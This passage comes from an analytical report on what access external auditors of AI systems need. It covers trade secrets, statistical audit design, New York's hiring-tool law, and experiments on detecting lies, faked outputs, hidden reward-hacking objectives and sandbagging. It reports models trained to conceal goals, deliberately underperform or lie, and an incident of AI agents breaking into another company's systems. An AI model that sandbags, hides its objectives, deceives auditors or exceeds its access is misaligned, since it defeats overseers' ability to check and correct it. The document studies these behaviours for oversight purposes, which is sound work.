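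Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. Motorola won roughly $764 million from a Chinese rival in 2020 for theft of radio technology, but the appeals court did not rule until 2024. A jury awarded the software company Appian more than $2 billion in 2022, but higher courts later ordered a new trial. A small non-profit auditor may be unable to pay even a final award, and a US court may have little power over a rival abroad.

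A court also cannot make the information secret again once it is public. Other kinds of legal protection seldom help. According to Gatto, copyright does not cover a model's architecture or training methods, and patent examiners often reject AI inventions as abstract ideas. Applying for a patent also usually makes the invention public within 18 months. A developer whose training procedure becomes public may therefore have no exclusive right to it.

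A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for an uncensored copy of METR's report on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the material did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it confidentially, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

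Byrne's reply is persuasive on competition, since no competitor would receive the report if the committee kept it confidential. But Anthropic would have to trust the committee to do so. Members of Parliament have immunity for what they say in parliamentary proceedings, so Anthropic could not sue a member who read out the secret passages in a debate. An auditor who signs a contract offers stronger legal protection.

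### Whether less access is enough

Cen and colleagues agree with developers that auditors often don't need full access, and consider black-box access more than enough in many cases. They warn that asking for unfettered access means asking for the "keys to the AI kingdom". The maker of the applicant tool could reasonably refuse to hand over its source code to an auditor who only wants to compare recommendation rates for men and women.

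But the developer's secrets are sometimes the evidence the auditor needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A new training method, for instance, may make a model much better at research and also explain why it misbehaves. An auditor who can't see the method may miss the explanation, and one who sees it but can't publish it has to ask readers to trust the conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

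A developer that chooses the narrower access can also steer the audit away from faults it knows about. If it knows of a fault in its training data, it can offer queries to the trained model instead of access to the data, and the auditor may never think to test for that fault. The developer's claim that less access is enough is therefore more convincing when someone else has decided what the audit needs.

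Even when an auditor needs to examine all four parts, the fear of leaks is a stronger reason to withhold copies than to stop the auditor from examining the parts on the developer's premises. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, but it gives evaluators deep access to its information so that they can report conclusions Anthropic could not otherwise support in public. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development includes independent evaluators with access to companies' internal processes.

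### Small companies and disclosure of structure

Small companies have particular reason to fear disclosing the untrained model because, as Cen and colleagues point out, larger companies can easily imitate it. A big recruitment firm could copy the applicant tool's way of sorting applications into job categories and sell the result to thousands of existing customers. The tool's small maker would gain almost nothing from a frontier company's disclosed structure, because it couldn't afford the training.

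A large company has less to fear from small competitors, but frontier companies also compete with each other, and a rival with plenty of chips can use a better design immediately. A rival that copied a design with the same advantage as Olmo Hybrid's, and so cut the cost of a $139 million training run by 49%, would save about $68 million. A frontier company has little to lose if its design resembles published ones, but may have a lot to lose if its design is original.

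The danger to small companies is also much greater if the disclosure is public. In a private audit of the applicant tool, the recruitment firm would learn the tool's structure only if the auditor leaked it. Cen and colleagues suggest that companies of different sizes could face different access requirements, which would reduce the burden on small companies. But a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the tool's maker is large or small, so size alone is a poor reason to excuse a company from an audit.

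### Other motives

Developers have further reasons to resist that have little to do with keeping ahead of competitors.

**Theft of weights.** Criminals or foreign governments could steal a model from an auditor and run it without the developer's safeguards. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor wouldn't bind a thief. Every extra copy gives attackers another target, and a small audit firm is unlikely to be as secure as a frontier company. This risk applies only to the trained model, and the developer can largely avoid it by keeping the weights on its own machines.

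**Personal data.** The applicant tool's training data contains names, work histories and perhaps health information. The applicants gave these to an employer and may not expect an auditor to read them. In the European Union, the developer needs a legal basis under data protection law to share them. The problem mainly affects the training data, although a trained model can also reproduce personal details it has memorised. Trusting the auditor doesn't solve the problem, because the information is about the applicants rather than the company.

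A developer's contracts with data suppliers may prevent it from giving an auditor the full training dataset. AI companies have bought licences from news organisations such as the Associated Press and the Financial Times, and a licence may allow a developer to train on articles but not to share copies. Giving the auditor those copies could then break the contract, even if the auditor leaked nothing. Future licences could permit audits, but that doesn't help with data the developer has already licensed.

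**Copyright liability.** Some of the largest developers face lawsuits accusing them of mass copyright infringement. Transparency Coalition says this is why companies balk at disclosing even basic information about their data. It gives no evidence about any particular company's motives, but the incentive is real. If an auditor found pirated books in a dataset, the authors' lawyers could try to obtain the audit report. The developer therefore has a reason to hide the data even from an auditor who will never leak it to a competitor. From the public's point of view, this is a poor reason, because the audit may be partly meant to check whether the developer used the data lawfully.

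Some developers may resist because they want to avoid scrutiny. An auditor who reads the training procedure may learn that the developer knew about a fault and did nothing. One who has all four parts can also test whether the developer described its system honestly. A developer with something to hide can present its reluctance as concern for trade secrets, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the difference. An auditor can test this explanation by offering to work on the developer's premises, take no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. If the developer still refuses without pointing to a remaining risk, keeping secrets from competitors is probably not its main concern.

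The table shows which motives really concern the full combination.

| Motive | Main parts concerned | Does it depend on holding all four? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that someone will copy the current model | Trained model | No |
| Fear that someone will train an equivalent | Training data and procedure | No |
| Fear of helping a rival's next model | Mostly the training procedure | Only slightly: the other parts help the rival to check its work |
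| Imitation of a small company's design | Untrained model | No |
| Theft by criminals or governments | Trained model | No |
| Personal data | Training data, and sometimes the trained model | No |
| Contracts with data suppliers | Training data | No |
| Copyright liability | Training data | No |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Any part, especially the procedure | Partly: testing whether the parts belong together requires all four |

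Most of these worries would remain if an auditor asked for only one or two parts. For example, a developer cannot protect its weights by withholding the training data, or protect applicants' privacy by withholding the weights.

Dividing the parts among several auditors would not solve the problem either. Suppose each auditor has an independent 2% chance of leaking whatever it holds. If one auditor holds all four parts, the developer has a 2% chance of losing them all. If four auditors hold one part each, the chance of losing all four is almost zero, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or 7.8%. Dividing the parts helps only if they are worth much more together than separately. It probably would not help a frontier developer, for which losing the weights or the procedure alone would be serious.

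## How to work out what access an audit question needs

A developer may be right that an auditor can manage with less access, but someone has to check the claim. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for choosing between two claims on limited evidence. Once the auditor has written out every part of the test, they can see whether black-box access is enough and how many queries they need.

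### The parts of the test

The auditor starts with the requirement. Let *f* be the system, and let *g*(*f*) be a number that is positive only if the system breaks the rule. The system then complies if

*g*(*f*) ≤ 0.

Suppose a rule says that the applicant tool may recommend men and women at rates that differ by at most η. Then

*g*(*f*) = |*p*<sub>men</sub> − *p*<sub>women</sub>| − η.

If η is five percentage points, rates of 50% and 40% give *g* = 0.05, which is a breach. Rates of 50% and 47% give *g* = −0.02, so the tool complies. Other rules fit the same form. For a ban on harmful answers, *g* is the harm done by the system's worst answer minus the harm the rule allows.

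The auditor cannot calculate *g*(*f*) exactly, because that would require every application the tool might ever receive. Instead, they have evidence such as the tool's recommendations on a sample of applications. A decision rule turns the evidence into a verdict, for example "report a breach if the gap in the sample exceeds nine points".

Because the evidence is a sample, the auditor can reach the wrong verdict in two ways. The false positive rate is the chance of reporting a breach when the system complies, and the false negative rate is the chance of clearing the system when it doesn't. Auditors usually cap the false positive rate, often at 5%, and look for the decision rule that makes the false negative rate as small as possible. The cap is called the significance level, and the chance of catching a real breach is the test's power.

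The last part is the assumed model, which is what the auditor assumes about how the system produced the evidence. Nobody can calculate either error rate without one. For example, if every application in the sample is for an engineering job, the auditor must either assume that the tool treats nurses the same way or obtain applications from nurses.

Assumptions about the system can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. An auditor who knows from the untrained model that the tool is a logistic regression with 20 inputs can recover its learned values from 21 scored applications, then calculate its recommendations for any group of applicants. Without that knowledge, they would need a large sample. When an auditor needs an assumption but cannot check it, further access that would let them check it is worth requesting.

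### Who has to prove what

The auditor must also decide whether the tool should pass unless there is strong evidence of a breach, or fail unless there is strong evidence that it complies. Statisticians call the starting presumption, compliance or non-compliance, the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in court.

When evidence is scarce, the presumption determines the audit's conclusion. The table applies both presumptions to the five-point limit above, assuming the tool recommends about 45% of applicants and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the presumption.

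| Applications per group | Presuming compliance, the auditor reports a breach if the gap in the sample exceeds | Presuming non-compliance, the auditor clears the tool if the gap in the sample is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.6 points | No gap is small enough |
| 1,000 | 8.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 6.2 points | 3.8 points |

If a tool is presumed compliant, the maker of a biased tool gains by disclosing little. With 100 applications per group, a tool with a true gap of 12 points, more than twice the limit, passes about three times in four. If the tool is instead presumed non-compliant, it cannot pass, whatever the result, until the auditor has about 540 applications per group, so the maker of a fair tool wants to supply more.

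Cen and Alur do not recommend one presumption for every case. A regulator that cannot force companies to disclose evidence has good reason to presume non-compliance, but a small maker whose tool has processed only a few hundred applicants would then fail even if the tool were perfectly fair. Under either presumption, a maker that chooses which records to hand over can supply thousands and still leave out the worst year. An auditor who can query the tool avoids both problems by choosing which applications to submit.

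### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the United States to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The city passed it in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and candidates have received certain notices. The detailed rules, in the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), require the auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category.

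The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get an impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The agency that enforces workplace civil rights law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

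Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it prescribes the evidence for a hypothesis test but not the requirement to test against. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the audit and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The rules require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but they don't specify a presumption or an error rate. Cen and Alur point out that a test result can be significant only when the test rejects its presumption. If the auditor presumes that the tool treats men and women equally, and it does, the test will produce a significant result only by chance, however much data it uses. Taken literally, the rule would require an employer with a fair tool to keep supplying data until the test produced a false positive.

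A more sensible reading is that the sample should be large enough to catch a gap that matters. To tell two selection rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> apart, at 5% significance and with 80% power, the auditor needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

applications in each group. For rates of 50% and 40%, this gives 385, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 per group is enough. With only 100 per group, as in the example above, the auditor would miss a true gap of that size about 70% of the time. Smaller gaps take many more applications: about 1,560 per group for 50% and 45%, and 9,800 for 50% and 48%.

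Testing several groups further raises the number of applications needed. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons at 5% significance has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool is fair to everyone. Using a 0.5% level for each comparison lowers that chance to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about 650 applications per group instead of 390.

Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor who knows what the applicants are like probably needs no more than black-box access for this law, because it covers the tool's impact and not how the tool was built. But under the rules, auditors must use historical records, and may use test data, such as invented applications, only when there are too few records.

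An auditor could fill gaps in historical records by querying the system. According to *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, a summary by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In a set of 5,000 applications, that could be 99 people. The exclusion makes statistical sense, since 99 applications prove little, but it leaves the smallest minorities unprotected. An auditor with black-box access could submit 390 test applications for such a group, though the result would depend on how realistic they were.

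Applicants who do not state their sex or race are also left out of the calculation, because the rules forbid auditors to infer it. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 100 people who left the question blank. If all 100 were women, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published audits and found that missing data of this kind could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. They cite an earlier review in which 96% of 386 published impact ratios were above 0.8, a figure that is less reassuring given that missing data can hide violations.

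They also criticise the measures themselves. For a tool that scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, men and women could score above the median equally often and still have very different chances of an interview.

Many employers publish no audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Enforcement may become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division,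 and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities.

### Questions that queries cannot answer

Suppose two companies sell identical tools for screening applicants, both trained to match past recruiters' decisions. One company never considered the effect on women, while the other read an internal warning about it and went ahead. Both tools give the same answer to every query, so an auditor who relies only on queries will accuse the two companies equally often, whatever decision rule the auditor uses. If the auditor wrongly accuses the careless company 5% of the time, the auditor will also catch the company that knew only 5% of the time, however many queries the auditor sends.

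No number of queries can therefore show why a developer chose its objective. The auditor needs the training procedure and the records of how the company settled on it. Auditors can check any audit question the same way, by imagining two developers for whom the true answer differs and asking whether they could tell them apart with the access on offer. More of that access is useful only if they could, in which case they can work out how much they need.

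Queries alone also cannot prove that a chatbot follows some rules about behaviour, such as never giving a harmful answer. If 3,000 randomly chosen queries produce no harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A chatbot that answers a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. A regulator that presumes non-compliance would therefore have to state a failure rate it will tolerate.

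The calculation of 390 queries per group also assumes that the answers are genuine. The maker of the applicant tool could respond to a woman's application with the recommendation for a similar man, which would hide the gap. Black-box results are sure to reflect the system's behaviour in practice only if the deployed system produced them. Cen and Alur list being "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour as an advantage of black-box audits, and they leave protection against manipulation for future work. An auditor can reduce the risk by submitting some of the same applications through an ordinary customer's account.

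### Three simulated audits

Statistical formulas work well for simple averages, but no comparable formula exists for detecting faked answers or lies. Goyal and colleagues instead used experiments to measure how much access an auditor needs. They trained a small neural network to play the auditor, then varied three resources: how much of the model it could see, how many queries it got, and its own size, which stood for the auditor's computing power.

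The first level of access gave only the model's answers. The next added the scores or probabilities behind them, and further levels added the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

The score for the tests on manipulated answers and lies was the chance that the auditing network rated a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

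| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Size of the auditing network | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
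| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises by about 0.19 in total | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further one adds 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest networks | Helps up to about 100 queries | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger network | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

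**Fairness.** The network had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers produced a wide range of gaps by penalising the gap when training some classifiers and rewarding it when training others. More queries and a larger network reduced the error by up to ten percentage points, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by at most three. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which an auditor with black-box access already sees.

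The largest query budget was also only 50 per group, about an eighth of the number needed to tell 50% from 40% reliably. The benefit of computing power may partly reflect the method, since a human auditor could subtract one average from the other with a calculator.

**Manipulated answers.** Here a dishonest developer received one input and returned the classifier's response to another. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a substitute that was similar to the original input but produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. An auditing network given only the predictions scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries, because a yes-or-no answer contains no trace of the input that produced it.

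The raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information that later layers lose. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variation, the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction. These substitutes were borderline cases with scores close to zero, so an auditor who could see the scores caught nearly all of them. A regulator that based its access rules on cheating this careless would miss developers who cheat more carefully.

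The third test, on lies, used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with public weights. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true. Each model also received a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama denied that Bishkek was a city and said it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The auditing network received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The researchers counted a reply as a lie only if the model normally answered that question correctly.

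With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the network scored 0.90 on average. Given one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. A developer that revealed a single layer would therefore have given the auditor nearly all the benefit of full access to the layers.

The results behind these averages differed widely between models. The network scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used only the text of the replies. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, where access to deeper layers kept improving the score. If a regulator set its access requirements by testing only Gemma, an auditor of Mistral would have too little access.

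The scores also depended on the kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues took the networks trained on these instructed lies and tried them on three other kinds:

- a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question;
- it deliberately picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject;
- it claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself.

With full access and the most transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, where each reply was a single letter, the networks scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than chance.

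At every access level that included hidden layers, extra transcripts lowered the score on new kinds of lie by about 0.02 on average. The networks may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. An auditor seldom knows in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to what such a detector can do. To raise that score, the auditor probably needs examples of more kinds of lie, which neither deeper access nor more transcripts of the same kind would provide.

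### Exchange rates between resources

Goyal and colleagues say that two resources have an "exchange rate" if an auditor can give up some of one, receive more of the other, and do the audit equally well. They find this rate by drawing level curves, each of which joins all the combinations of access, queries and computing power that produce the same audit quality.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot answers "yes" to a question, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This takes up to about 9,600 queries if the auditor sees only the answers, but one query if the auditor also sees the model's probability for each answer. A developer that wants to keep the probabilities secret could offer the extra queries instead.

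A withheld hidden layer is harder to make up for in lie detection. On average, thirty times as many transcripts did not quite compensate for it, though on Mistral more transcripts could. When the auditor sees only predictions, extra queries do not help detect manipulated answers at all. A developer can therefore reasonably offer more queries in place of deeper access in a fairness audit, but not in a check for manipulated answers.

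Goyal and colleagues argue that rules should specify access, queries and computing power together for each audit purpose. A law that guarantees black-box access achieves very little if the developer can cap the auditor at 50 queries. The risks to the developer matter too. Extra queries can help someone distil a frontier model, so a developer may prefer revealing a few probabilities to allowing millions of answers.

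There are several reasons not to copy these exchange rates directly into a rule. The classifiers in the first two tests had only five inputs and fewer than 900 learned values each, and were trained on artificial data. Real hiring tools are larger and messier. The auditors were also simulated, and the auditing networks in those two tests were trained on more than 1,000 other classifiers for which the researchers knew the right answer. Someone auditing a single hiring tool would have no such training set. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources, so the scores may understate what is possible. The charts of level curves, however, overstate the performance of every combination, because they plot the best of the 64 runs, chosen by test score.

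A researcher needs every level of access and the true answers to draw the curves. This is easy with public models but requires the developer's help with a closed one. A developer could run the experiment on its own model, but it would have an interest in finding that less access is enough.

The experiments varied access only to the trained model, not to the training data or training procedure, which is the largest gap for anyone choosing among the four parts of the pipeline. The researchers leave training data to future work. They do cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. But one game is not enough to establish how many queries would make up for a withheld dataset, so regulators do not yet have a figure to use.

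## Which partial combinations are worth requiring

Without such a figure, a regulator choosing a partial combination must rely on argument and a few experiments in which auditors looked for planted flaws. Nearly every proposal starts with queries to the trained model and adds other kinds of access, but experts dispute how much queries alone can reveal.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Cen and Alur hold that a meaningful audit needs at least black-box access. Casper and colleagues say in their title that such access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Both can be right, since black-box access may be necessary but not sufficient, and Cen and Alur also call it "not always sufficient".

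Cen and Alur start with query access, partly because the same tests work on many systems and still work after a developer changes a model's architecture. The auditor adds other access if the question requires it. Casper and colleagues instead match the access to how much scrutiny people want. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

Developers have lobbied over this starting point. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as tests of inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

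They give several reasons why queries are not enough. A chatbot often has separate filters for its inputs and outputs. If it refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who can only query the whole product can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filters. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models made them. Queries also give the developer little help in fixing problems. The developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may not remove the cause.

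Casper and colleagues also match fourteen evaluation techniques to the access each one needs. Four need only queries, such as standard test sets and manual attempts to provoke bad answers. Six need probabilities or the model's internals. The remaining four, including examining the data and using the source code, need material from outside the model, so even an auditor with all the weights cannot use them. This is a good reason to combine types of access instead of only asking for deeper access to the model.

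Auditors can overcome some of these limits with better query access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, classifies several privileges that ordinary customers lack as black-box access. Auditors can switch off the filters, which lets them test the model and its filters separately. They can also query versions without safety training and read the model's reasoning.

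Seeing probabilities or scores can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes audits that stop once the evidence is clear enough. For one classifier, an auditor who saw only decisions needed 2,349 queries on average, while one who saw the raw numbers behind the decisions needed 708. In an easier case, with a much larger gap between groups, the averages were 191 and 77.

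For some audits, even Cen and Alur's minimum is unnecessary. Checking whether a dataset contains pirated books doesn't require knowing how the deployed system behaves. Auditors can also investigate a past incident without querying the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, outside investigators could not query the model involved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They could study what the agents had done, but could not test whether the model would do it again. For questions about how a system behaves now, the minimum seems right.

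### Queries with written disclosures

The easiest thing to add to query access is a written description of the training data and procedure. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers disclose and justify how they obtained and cleaned their data, how balanced it is, and which objective they chose. A regulator can require this without deciding in advance which choices are right.

Suppose the maker of the applicant tool writes that it removed all past applications with a career break of more than two years, because the dates were often wrong. This statement alone doesn't show that the tool treats anyone unfairly. Queries alone might show that the tool recommends fewer women, but the auditor wouldn't know where to look for the reason. With both the statement and queries, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in whether they include a career break. If the tool rejects the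 ones with a break, the auditor has evidence linking the harm to the maker's decision to remove those past applications.

Queries can also test what a developer discloses. Developers of language models often publish a knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of the newest material in the training data. Cen and Alur warn that a single date can hide large differences between tasks. An auditor can ask the model about events with known dates in medicine, law and sport to find out when its knowledge of each field ends.

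Such disclosures expose little, because a description contains neither the records nor the code. But the auditor has to take the developer's word for most of it. Brundage and colleagues say that the lightest of their four kinds of audit, which relies on similar statements, cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice.

### Queries with the objective and internal test results

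An auditor can check internal test results by repeating the tests. Suppose the applicant tool recommends 50% of men and 45% of women. Its maker tests it on ten separate samples, each with 390 men and 390 women, and reports only the most favourable result. Results from samples of this size have a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, and the lowest of ten results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. The reported gap will therefore average

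5 − 1.54 × 3.6 ≈ −0.5 points,

which slightly favours women. An auditor who runs one test of the same size will probably find a larger gap, but the maker can attribute the difference to chance. An auditor who also sees all ten results knows that the maker picked the best one.

The stated objective and the internal results together can also show what a developer knew, which no number of queries can do. At Facebook, an auditor with the ranking formula and the data scientists' later finding about angry reactions could have asked, without seeing any user's data, why the company kept the weighting.

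The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard recommends something close to this combination. According to Charnock and colleagues, it says evaluators should get existing internal test results and information about the training process and data, where relevant. Companies sometimes offer much less. In one evaluation, OpenAI only confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement exposes almost nothing about OpenAI's system, but METR could not check it.

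Full test reports may describe weaknesses in a model's safeguards or contain information about particular pathogens, so a leak could endanger the public as well as the developer's business. A short description of the training objective reveals far less than the training code and settings.

### Weights with training data

The main experimental evidence for this combination is the auditing game that Marks and co-authors ran in 2025, which Goyal and colleagues cite. A team with the weights and the training data found the flaw hidden in a model, while a team limited to queries failed. In an auditing game, some researchers train a model with a secret flaw and others try to find it. Here the flaw was a hidden objective, reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the measure used in training without doing what the developer wanted. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal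 this objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Only the team limited to queries failed.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the game as showing that asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, could reveal it, but they require access to the model's internals.

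The game does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful teams had both and the team that failed had neither. Separating the two effects would have required some teams with only the weights and others with only the data. There were also only four teams, so if access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team limited to queries.

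Later work suggests that an auditor with access to both can still fail by using it badly. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining the model's internals. The agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

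Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test of the weights half of the combination. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

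With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best results came from tools that let it control the format of the conversation. It could write the beginning of the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message, or make the model continue raw text. When a second AI model produced many varied prompts for these tools, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues count the tools as black-box, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. A rule that grants auditors black-box access should specify whether that access includes these tools.

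Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on those trained most strongly against confessing. The investigator sometimes failed to understand useful evidence the tools produced, or was distracted by them from better ideas. A skilled human might have used them better.

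None of the tools let the investigator search the training data. Lamerton and Roger found that inspecting the data flagged planted examples when black-box tests largely missed the behaviour. Access to the data may therefore be a stronger reason to require this combination than access to the weights. But when researchers plant a flaw through training examples, the examples openly show or describe it. A flaw that develops by accident during reinforcement learning may have no such example to find.

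Access to the weights and access to the training data are most useful together when one provides a lead and the other confirms it. Suppose an auditor finds that the applicant tool's internal activity changes sharply when an application mentions part-time work. The auditor can then search the training data for such applications and may find that past recruiters rejected nearly all of them. This would help explain the tool's behaviour, whereas with the weights alone the auditor would learn only that the tool reacts to part-time work.

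In return, the developer exposes an exact copy of the model and the data for training its next one. Brundage and colleagues include both parts only in their two highest levels of audit. Casper and colleagues also favour combining access to the model's internals with access to data and documents for audits that need more scrutiny.

### Weights with fine-tuning

An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find out whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. This matters if the model is sandbagging (concealing what it can do during a test), because a developer that relied on the test might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

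*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a team had to sort five models into sandbaggers and harmless ones. Two performed worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. Marks and co-authors' game had no harmless models, so it could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

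For the first 160 person-hours, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, wrongly accusing all three harmless models and missing one sandbagger. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, without learning how it had done. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but got two of the five right overall. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

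This design isolates the effect of access better than Marks and co-authors' game, because the same people examined the same models before and after the change. But they also had more time, and an improvement of one model in five could easily be luck.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. A regulator that only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need that proof, because it can test the model after fine-tuning.

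The training worked when the example came from the same test but failed when it came from tests on which the model was not sandbagging, so the auditor needs a correct answer for every kind of task that matters. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of goals they developed themselves.

Auditors can also fine-tune a model to test how robust its safeguards are. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can.

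An auditor can do much of the fine-tuning an audit needs without holding the weights. The developer can train the model on the auditor's examples, using its own machines, and return only the new version's answers. OpenAI has offered customers fine-tuning of this kind. A regulator can therefore require developers to provide fine-tuning well before it requires them to hand over the weights. The auditor needs deeper access to examine the model's internal activity or to choose an unusual training objective. In the sandbagging game, examining the internals correctly flagged one model on many tasks but also produced false alarms.

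### Data and procedure without the model

An auditor with both the data and the procedure can judge whether the developer dealt with the data's faults. Suppose only 12% of the applicant tool's training examples come from women. The effect depends partly on the procedure, which may give those examples more weight. But an auditor who reads that the developer reweighted some examples can't tell whether it did so sensibly without knowing how unbalanced the data was.

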